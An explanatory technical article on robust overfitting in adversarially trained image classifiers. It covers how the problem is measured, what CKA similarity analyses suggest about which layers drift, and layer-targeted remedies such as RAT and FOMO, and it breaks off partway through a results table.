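# Robust overfitting in adversarially trained neural networks: which layers it affects and what causes it

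## What is robust overfitting and how is it measured?

Robust overfitting is a problem in adversarial training, the standard way of making an image classifier resist inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. Early in training, the network becomes more robust on both the training images and new ones. After a certain point, its robustness keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) defines robust overfitting this way. It seldom happens in ordinary training, where accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly, so practitioners usually train image classifiers for as long as they can.

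### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a limit called the perturbation budget (ε), so that a network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Most work on robust overfitting applies the same limit to each colour value separately (an ℓ∞ budget), usually with ε = 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many.

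Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\ \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to the image. The outer minimum means choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, averaged over the data. In practice, the training program alternates between attacking a batch of images using the current weights and updating the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary ones.

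An exact solution of the inner problem would give a guarantee, since a low enough loss under the worst allowed change means that no allowed change fools the network. But the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

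where α is the step size.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, PGD can change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. It starts at a random point in that range, say 125, and computes the gradient, whose sign shows whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss. If raising it would raise the loss, PGD adds two levels, however steep the slope, giving 127. If the next gradient has the same sign, the value goes to 129 and is clipped back to 128. All 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel image change at the same time, so the third gradient may well have the opposite sign, in which case the value drops to 126. Ten steps of two levels add up to 20, more than the 16 levels between the two ends of the range, so every value has time to cross from one end to the other. PGD also clips each value to the range of valid colours, so a value of 252 can rise by only three.

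The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step of a similar kind. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD's many small steps come close to the best any gradient-based attack can do. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The attacks ended at different points around each image, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is good evidence for their claim on those networks, but they acknowledged that there could be rare, much worse changes that gradients do not lead to.

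### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, and robust error is the share it misclassifies. A better attack might succeed on images where this one fails, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure but never lower. For this reason, robust accuracy should be reported with the name of the attack used to measure it.

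AutoAttack is a common attempt to standardise the measurement of adversarial robustness. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined two versions of PGD, which need no hand-set step size and maximise different losses, with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. They kept every setting the same across datasets and networks so that poor tuning couldn't weaken the test. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because some networks resist one almost completely but are still fooled by another. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

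AutoAttack takes more computing time than a short run of PGD, so researchers who want a measurement after every pass through the training data generally use PGD. Most curves of robust overfitting are therefore based on PGD.

### The networks

Most of the experiments use residual networks, which are built from blocks. Each block passes its input through two or more convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide over the image) and then adds the input back to the result. A stage is a group of consecutive blocks that work at the same image resolution. Each new stage halves the height and width of the network's internal images and doubles the number of channels (the separate filter outputs).

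Two designs appear repeatedly. The layout below follows the *robust overfitting* code that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) released, for 32×32-pixel images.

| Part | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet, width factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 channels, 32×32 | 16 channels, 32×32 |
| Stage 1 | 64 channels, 32×32 | 160 channels, 32×32 |
| Stage 2 | 128 channels, 16×16 | 320 channels, 16×16 |
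| Stage 3 | 256 channels, 8×8 | 640 channels, 8×8 |
| Stage 4 | 512 channels, 4×4 | none |
| Linear classifier | 512 inputs | 640 inputs |

PreActResNet-18 has four stages, each with two blocks of two convolutional layers. The first convolution and the classifier bring the total to 18 layers. Early layers are nearer the input and later layers nearer the output, but the boundary between them varies from paper to paper. The code labels the stages of PreActResNet-18 "layer1" to "layer4" and the three stages of the WideResNet "block1" to "block3", so "layer 4" in a paper may well mean the whole fourth stage.

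The stages also differ greatly in size. By the channel counts above, stage 4 of PreActResNet-18 holds about three quarters of the network's roughly 11 million weights, while stage 1 holds just over 1%. Intervening on stage 4 therefore affects most of the network's weights, which complicates comparisons between stages.

### The study that named it

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and made the measurements that later work builds on. In their main experiment, they repeated Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, a ten-step PGD attack and ε = 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150.

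Shortly after the first drop, robust error on the test images reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 13.4% at the end, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in robust error.

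Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three more datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The last column below gives the change in error on unaltered images from the best robust checkpoint to the end of training.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Best robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) | Rise (points) | Change in ordinary test error (points) |
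|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | +2.4 |
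| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | +23.1 |

The ImageNet rows look the most dramatic, but they deserve the least weight because Rice and colleagues continued training released networks that were already robust instead of training from scratch. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost nine points in the ℓ∞ error over the last five epochs. Ordinary accuracy collapsed as well, which it did not do on the smaller datasets, so the problem may have been broader than a loss of robustness.

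Rice and colleagues also report the ℓ2 budget for ImageNet inconsistently, as 76/255 in their table, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has the same mismatch between table and text. They actually ran with a budget of 3, which is the value in their training script. The table's 76/255 is probably a typo for 765/255, which equals 3.

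Robust overfitting also occurs without PGD training. In networks trained with single-step FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, robust error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. This happened even though Rice and colleagues had chosen a step size small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, a separate and more sudden failure of single-step training. Wider networks overfit as well.

### Two gaps

Researchers measure robust overfitting with two gaps that are easy to confuse. The best-to-last gap is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the end of training. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it is 56.8 − 48.6 = 8.2 points, the same as the rise in error. The robust generalisation gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy at the same checkpoint.

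One training log in the *robust overfitting* repository shows how the two develop over a shorter run. A PreActResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs, and the learning rate dropped once, from 0.1 to 0.01, at epoch 60.

| Epoch | Robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) | Robust generalisation gap (points) | Ordinary test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (just before the drop) | 46.0 | 47.2 | −1.2 | 73.4 |
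| 64 (best) | 56.3 | 52.6 | 3.7 | 81.1 |
| 84 | 60.7 | 50.7 | 10.0 | 82.1 |
| 109 (last) | 63.9 | 48.1 | 15.8 | 83.3 |

At the end of training, the generalisation gap is 15.8 points and the best-to-last gap is 4.5 points. Most of the generalisation gap comes from rising training accuracy, which is harmless. Only the best-to-last gap measures the accuracy lost by training too long. A positive generalisation gap is also not enough to show robust overfitting, because there was already one at the best checkpoint.

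Both gaps depend partly on how they are measured. The program computes training accuracy as a running average over the epoch, on randomly cropped and flipped images and with weights that are still changing, and then tests the finished weights on clean crops. This lowers the training figure relative to the test figure, so the negative gap at epoch 59 does not mean that the network handled new images better than familiar ones. The best-to-last gap depends on what counts as "last", because robust test accuracy in this run fell from 50.1% to 48.1% within the final five epochs. Rice and colleagues average the last five epochs in their tables, which would make the gap in this run 3.5 points instead of 4.5. They also take the best value from a long series of noisy measurements on the test set, which slightly inflates the peak. A method whose accuracy merely fluctuates from epoch to epoch will therefore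 show a gap too. They found a 6.9-point gap in a run that added unlabelled images to the training data, and attributed it mainly to such fluctuations.

A network can have a small gap of either kind and still perform poorly, so papers that claim to reduce robust overfitting also need to report robust accuracy.

### The learning rate

The best checkpoint came just after the first drop in the learning rate, which suggested that the learning rate schedule might contribute to robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues compared their schedule of abrupt drops with four smoother ones on CIFAR-10, using PreActResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs, another lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, a third followed a cosine curve down to zero, and the fourth raised it to 0.2 before lowering it to zero. None removed robust overfitting. They gave smoother learning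 curves, but the best checkpoint of each was worse than the best checkpoint under abrupt drops.

Unlike the other schedules, the rising and falling schedule reached its best result near the end of training. This seems to depend on the length of training. When Rice and colleagues extended the schedule to 300 epochs, both the best and the final result got worse. With FGSM training, they could pick a 50-epoch run that finished at 53.2% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run, but a longer run on the same schedule overfitted again.

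A low learning rate appears to matter more than the drop itself. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, test robustness was already declining before the rate was lowered; under the ℓ2 budget, the decline began after the ninth epoch. By contrast, a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.3 stayed at about 37% robust accuracy on the training data and 39% on the test data up to epoch 99. It showed no sign of overfitting, but it was not very robust. After the rate fell to 0.01, robust test accuracy rose to 51.3% within 17 epochs, then slipped to 49.9% by epoch 149. Simply keeping the rate high is therefore not a solution, because the network needs the lower rate to become more robust, even though it later overfits at that rate.

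### Early stopping and the weaker remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint and discarding the rest of the run. Choosing the checkpoint by its test-set score biases the result, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it with a separate validation set. They held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the held-out images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test set. This was a single run, but the 0.2-point difference is small next to the rises in the table of datasets.

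Early stopping also explains part of the improvement credited to TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary against robust accuracy and was considered a clear advance on PGD training. The published TRADES code stops training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, which is effectively early stopping. Under Rice and colleagues' attack, the TRADES network had 45.0% robust error at its best checkpoint and 50.6% after a full 200 epochs, while plain PGD training with early stopping had 43.2%. The early-stopped networks also did well under AutoAttack, a stronger test, ranking fifth on its CIFAR-10 list in April 2020 and first among networks trained without extra data.

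Measured robust error also depends on the attack. The same PGD-trained checkpoint had 42.3% robust error under the somewhat weaker attack from the TRADES code, instead of 43.2%. A one-point difference between papers can therefore come from the attack alone.

Rice and colleagues then tested common methods for reducing ordinary overfitting, using PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tried each method at several strengths, and the results here are for the best one. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of every training image, ended training with 48.8% robust error. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, ended with 49.1%, and its error on unaltered images was 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, ended with 53.0%. All three had higher robust error than early stopping, which had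 46.9%. Combining them with early stopping brought no real improvement, as their best checkpoints had between 46.3% and 48.6% robust error, about the same as early stopping alone or worse.

The result for the ℓ2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights, is unclear because Rice and colleagues report two different final errors. Their main table gives a best error of 46.4%, a final error of 55.2% and a difference of 55.2. The last number is plainly the final error copied into the wrong column, and should be 8.8. The conference version has the same mistake. Their appendix gives a final error of 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0, but still lists the difference as 8.8. The lower final error fits the text better, because they call the ℓ2 penalty the best of the explicit penalties, and at 55.2% it would be worse than the ℓ1 penalty. With either final error, the ℓ2 penalty does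 worse than early stopping.

Strong enough ℓ1 or ℓ2 regularisation eliminated the robust generalisation gap, but only because the network no longer fitted the training data well. Its robust test error was higher than that of a network stopped early.

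## Which layers keep changing while a network overfits?

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting at the network's output, so their results don't show where inside the network it happens. One way to investigate this is to save the network after every epoch, run the same images through each saved copy and compare a given layer's outputs. If a layer's output settles long before test robustness starts to fall, that layer seems a less likely source of the overfitting than one whose output shifts at the same time. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* and concluded that the later layers overfit, but their conclusion depends heavily on the similarity measure they used.

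### How CKA compares layers

A layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its activations. To compare two layers, centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes how similar every pair of images is in each layer, then scores from 0 to 1 how closely the two sets of similarities match. It compares similarities rather than individual activations because the lists may have different lengths and two networks can learn the same features in a different order.

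Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the linear version that most later work uses. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Let Y hold the activations of another layer, or of the same layer at another epoch, for the same images. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

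where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. For example, if four images produce centred activations x = (1, 1, −1, −1) in one layer and y = (2, 0, 0, −2) in the other, the dot product of x and y is 4 and their sums of squares are 4 and 8, so CKA is 4²/(4 × 8) = 0.5. Both neurons put the first and last images on opposite sides of zero, but only y separates the first two images.

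Doubling every value of y, or reversing all the signs, leaves the score at 0.5. In larger layers, reordering the neurons or rotating all the activations together also leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images (provided the activations have full rank). Convolutional layers easily reach that size. The first stage of a WideResNet with width factor 10 outputs 163,840 values per image, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images.

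### Early stages settle first

Cianfarani and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, width factor 10) on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. After every epoch, they recorded activations on unaltered images at the end of each of the three stages and after the pooling layer that averages the last stage's output. They then computed CKA between each layer's activations at that epoch and at epoch 100, and averaged the scores over three random seeds.

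After about ten epochs, the outputs of the first two stages closely resembled their final state and changed little afterwards. The third stage and the pooling layer kept changing. At around epoch 30, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the later layers became less similar both to their state at epoch 30 and to their final state, while the earlier layers stayed as they were.

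The network finished with 98.2% robust accuracy on the training images and 44.2% on the test images, a large robust generalisation gap. (Two other tables in the paper give 46.3% and 48.9% on test images for the same design, probably from separate runs or checkpoints.) But Cianfarani and colleagues date the start of overfitting by the loss, which can rise without any fall in robust accuracy if the network assigns higher probability to the wrong labels for images it already misclassifies. The best checkpoint therefore did not necessarily occur at epoch 30.

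Cianfarani and colleagues also compared every epoch with every other epoch, this time on attacked images. The later layers at different epochs resembled each other only within the first 30 epochs and again near the end of training. The pattern was weaker on unaltered images. They say this "clearly shows" that training passed through several local minima of the loss. That goes too far, because CKA compares activations and doesn't measure the shape of the loss.

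Adversarial training was also much less steady than ordinary training. A layer's activations changed little from one epoch to the next in ordinary training, but could make very large jumps in adversarial training. Larger budgets and wider networks made the jumps worse. These jumps complicate the main result, which uses epoch 100 as its reference point, because a jump just before epoch 100 would make every earlier epoch look more distant. Averaging three runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

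### When the pattern changes

With ε = 16/255, the second stage took longer to settle, and the instability appeared in earlier layers and sooner in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets, up to 8/255. If that trend continues to 16/255, early layers may be more involved when overfitting is severe. But the instability at 16/255 began very early in training, so it may instead come from the difficulty of learning under such a strong attack.

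Results from the narrowest network, with width factor 1, fit the idea that layer drift and overfitting go together. This network reached only 50.9% robust accuracy on its training images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so it had much less room to overfit. Its layers stayed stable at every budget.

Cianfarani and colleagues saw the drift with PGD training but not with TRADES, and they took this as a sign that CKA picks up real differences in training. But Rice and colleagues found that TRADES also overfits over a full 200 epochs. Cianfarani and colleagues trained for half as long, so their TRADES network may have overfitted less, but if it did overfit, robust overfitting can happen without the drift.

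### Unusually similar distant layers

CKA can also compare different layers of one finished network. In large networks with ordinary training, long runs of consecutive layers typically have very similar activations and differ from the layers outside the run. This pattern is called a "block structure", though the runs are not the same as residual blocks. In Cianfarani and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, this structure faded and even distant layers had similar activations. Larger perturbation budgets strengthened the effect, while a tenfold increase in width barely changed it. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 with two other measures, SVCCA and orthogonal Procrustes, so it does not depend on CKA alone. They suggest that the layers of a robust network specialise less. If so, the division between early and later layers is also less sharp than in an ordinary network.

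A few unusual images may account for part of the contrast, though. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the block structure of ordinary networks to small groups of images, such as those with blue backgrounds, that produce far larger activations than the rest. When they left out the 10% most dominant images, the structure disappeared in all three ResNet-164 networks they examined. A robust network could therefore lack the structure simply because no small group of images dominates its activations. Repeating the comparison between ordinary and robust networks without the dominant images would test this.

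### Does a changing layer overfit?

Cianfarani and colleagues say that the drop in similarity "strongly indicates" that the later layers have overfitted. The drop is suggestive, but there are several ways for a layer to change without overfitting, or to overfit without changing.

A layer that has stopped changing may still hold information that the network later uses to overfit. Suppose an early layer has learned by epoch 10 to pass on a detail found only in a few training images. The detail contributes to overfitting only once the third stage learns to associate it with those images' labels. CKA would then show a change only in the third stage, although the overfitting also depends on the early layer.

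Conversely, a layer may change a lot without overfitting. Early layers also settled first in ordinary training, so this order is not specific to robust overfitting. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, the block structure takes shape early but the activations within it keep changing substantially. In Rice and colleagues' main experiment, the weights kept changing at a high learning rate for 100 epochs before robust test error began to rise.

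A later layer's activations can change even if its own weights do not, because they depend on every layer before it. The steady CKA scores of the first two stages make it less likely that changes in earlier layers fully explain the changes in later ones, but small changes in those two stages could still grow as they pass through the third.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that a layer's distance from its final state tracks overfitting. In the wide networks, the later layers moved away from their final state after about epoch 30 and then came back towards it. Some return is inevitable, because at epoch 100 each layer is compared with itself. But these layers were closer to their final state at epoch 30 than in the middle of training. Robust test error was still high at the end of training in Rice and colleagues' runs, so if distance tracked overfitting, the network at epoch 30 should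 have been further from the final one than the networks in between.

The main problem, which Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion, is that their method finds only correlations between what happens in individual layers and how the whole network performs. They write that establishing causes would take further work.

### What CKA can miss

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Nguyen and colleagues write linear CKA in terms of principal components, the separate directions of variation in each set of activations:

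$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Each λ is the variance along one component, and each u is a unit vector that records where the images lie along it. Suppose a layer has two components, with variances 10 and 1. If training leaves the large one alone and replaces the small one with an unrelated component of the same variance, CKA is still 100/101, or about 0.99. A later layer's output could depend on the small component, but CKA would barely fall when that component changed.

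Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that the similarity measure CKA can miss changes that reduce accuracy in BERT, a language model. They removed principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and tested how well a simple classifier could judge a sentence's sentiment from the rest. They had to remove 97% of the components before CKA showed a bigger difference than the one between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. By then, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining distance, passed the same threshold with about 85% of the components removed, when accuracy was 70%.

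Cianfarani and colleagues knew of this result but argued that it did not affect theirs, because they never compared networks after removing components. That argument seems too narrow, since small components have little effect on any CKA comparison, whether someone removes them or training changes them.

CKA could miss the changes that cause robust overfitting, because it can stay high in most layers even when an attack changes many of the network's answers. In Cianfarani and colleagues' robust network, CKA showed very similar activations on unaltered and attacked images until the last ten or so layers, counting each normalisation and activation step as a layer. Yet the attack lowered the network's accuracy on test images from 87.6% to 44.2%, so it changed the answer on more than 40% of them. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports similarly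 close activations in adversarially trained networks under three learning schemes.

Using unaltered images for the main curves adds to this difficulty. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows test images that a network classifies robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The network still classifies these images correctly without an attack, which suggests that they have moved closer to a decision boundary without losing the features that identify them. The study does not separate the layers, but it suggests that robust overfitting may change activations on unaltered images only slightly.

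### What CKA can exaggerate

A low score can also be misleading. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a subset of images, or just one, far enough in one direction can sharply lower linear CKA, even if the same classifier still separates the classes equally well.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 for 5,000 images and −1 for 5,000 others. If one image's value then changes from 1 to 101, a classifier that checks only whether the value is positive gives the same answers as before, but CKA between the two versions is about 0.5. As that image's value increases further, CKA approaches 0.0001. Real networks can produce such outliers. The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found lay orders of magnitude further out along the main component than the median image. A few such images could therefore cause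 some of the jumps between epochs in adversarial training.

Recent theory supports this. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero even when two networks compute the same function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA.

Similarity measures have different weaknesses, so using several would help. Cianfarani and colleagues used several to compare distant layers, but only CKA for their curves over training, partly because it ran about ten times faster than Procrustes. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses CKA, Procrustes and two other measures to compare robust networks, but does not follow their layers through training. The epoch-by-epoch result appears to have no published replication as of October 2026.

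It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a variant of CKA that is more sensitive to small-scale structure and finds larger differences between a transformer's layers than standard CKA shows. A comparison of how transformers and residual networks overfit could therefore depend on the version of CKA used.

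### Freezing the first stage

In one experiment, Cianfarani and colleagues intervened in training by freezing the first stage of a WideResNet-28-5, half as wide as their main network, at different points during the first 40 epochs. The rest of the network trained until epoch 100. When they froze the stage after two epochs, the network's highest robust validation accuracy was about 43%. Freezing it later raised this figure, which levelled off at 46–47% when they froze the stage at about epoch 20 or later.

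CKA scores within the first stage, measured on attacked images, levelled off at about the same time. This is good evidence that CKA can indicate when an early stage has learned most of what the network needs from it, and Cianfarani and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to freeze such stages, which would save computing time. The results also suggest that a stage can look nearly finished before it is. In the wider network, the first stage already resembled its final state by epoch 10, but freezing the stage at that point in this experiment still lowered robust accuracy somewhat.

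Cianfarani and colleagues recorded only the highest accuracy in each run, not the final accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the first stage contributes to robust overfitting. If freezing that stage at epoch 20 left the gap between the two unchanged, this would support their view that the later layers are responsible, but if the gap shrank, the first stage must have contributed despite its steady CKA scores. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) comes closer to such a test and reports that a ResNet-18 still overfits when only its last two stages continue to learn.

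## What happens when only some layers are regularised or reset?

A more direct way to find out which layers cause robust overfitting is to interfere with some of them during training and check whether the network still overfits. Two groups did this with the later layers in 2024. One regularised them, which limits how closely they can fit the training data, and the other repeatedly replaced some of their weights with random numbers. Both report that robust overfitting almost disappeared. But the resets account for only part of the improvement credited to them, and the test that compared resets in different stages of the network changed far more weights in the later stages than in the early ones.

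### Regularising the later layers

Duke Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, divided a network into a series of parts and examined how each part affects robust overfitting. They conclude that robust overfitting is mostly related to how training adjusts the weights in the later parts. This goes further than the CKA results, which show only that the later layers' activations keep changing.

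Duke Nguyen and colleagues used this finding to build a training scheme called robust adversarial training (RAT). Standard adversarial training treats the network as a single unit, whereas RAT optimises the front parts as usual on each small batch of images and adds extra regularisation to the later parts. RAT is a prototype that can work with different regularisation measures, and they designed two versions of it. They report that RAT eliminates robust overfitting and makes networks more robust than standard adversarial training does.

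If regularising the later parts of a network removes robust overfitting, then the overfitting depends on those parts being free to fit the training data closely. The early parts may also play a role. Regularising the whole network can reduce robust overfitting too, as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does by shifting the weights during training in the direction that most raises the loss. The later stages of a residual network contain most of its weights, so regularising only those stages may work for the same reason as regularising the whole network. Separating the two explanations requires applying the same measure at the same strength to the early parts alone, the later parts alone and the whole network.

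### Resetting weights in the later stages

Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, took a different approach. Their method, FOMO (Forget to Mitigate Overfitting), takes its inspiration from research suggesting that active forgetting helps the brain to generalise. On a PreActResNet-18, it works like this:

1. The program trains the whole network against PGD attacks until epoch 105, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate.
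2. It picks 3.5% of the weights in stages 3 and 4 at random and replaces them with new random values.
3. It trains the whole network for another five epochs. The early stages, which never undergo a reset, can still change during this time.
4. It adds the result to a running average of the network's weights, which Ramkumar and colleagues call the stable model.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until epoch 200, then uses the stable model to classify new images.

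In symbols, the reset in each layer is

$$\theta \leftarrow M\odot\theta + (1-M)\odot r$$

where M is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, r holds the new random values and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A one in M keeps the old weight and a zero replaces it. The resets are spread thinly. A filter in the widest layers of stage 4 has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights and loses about 161 of them at a time. But they add up, because the pseudocode schedules 19 resets. If each draws its weights independently, about half of the weights in stages 3 and 4 go through at least one reset by the end of training (1 − 0.965¹⁹ ≈ 0.49).

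After the first 105 epochs, the program also adds a consistency loss, which pulls the network's predictions towards those of the stable model:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\phi(x)\big) + \lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f_θ is the network in training and f_φ is the stable model. D measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The network therefore learns from the correct label and from the probabilities the stable model assigns to all the classes, for both the unaltered and the attacked image.

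The paper's description of how the stable model is updated is hard to reconcile with its results. It gives the update as φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ, applied at the end of each five-epoch phase. After 19 such updates, the starting weights would still make up about 98% of the average, so the stable model would hardly have changed. Yet without the consistency loss, the stable model's robust accuracy fell by 2.6 points from its best checkpoint to its last. The code probably updates the average much more often, perhaps after every batch, but the paper leaves the amount of averaging unclear.

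The full method nearly closed the best-to-last gap in every setting Ramkumar and colleagues tested. The table gives robust test accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20), averaged over three random seeds.

| Dataset and network | Budget | PGD training, best (%) | PGD training, last (%) | FOMO, best (%) | FOMO, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.32 | 44.44 | 56.68 | 56.46 |
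| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.45 | 48.16 | 59.69 | 59.23 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 32.07 | 31.67 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.60 | 45.13 | 59.63 | 59.06 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 72.69 | 72.28 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 45.60 | 45.16 |

On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, FOMO also lowered final robust accuracy on the training images from 92% to 69%, and the robust generalisation gap shrank from about 48 points to 13. Robust test accuracy still ended higher than with early stopping, which was not the case for Rice and colleagues' strong ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties.

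### How much of the improvement comes from the resets?

FOMO combines resets, weight averaging and a consistency loss, and only the resets target particular stages. Ramkumar and colleagues measured what each part adds by introducing them one at a time on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. In a separate comparison, they also tested weight averaging alone under AutoAttack. Together, the results look like this:

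| Training | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | PGD-20, gap (points) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | AutoAttack, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.32 | 44.44 | 7.88 | 47.72 | 42.60 | 5.12 |
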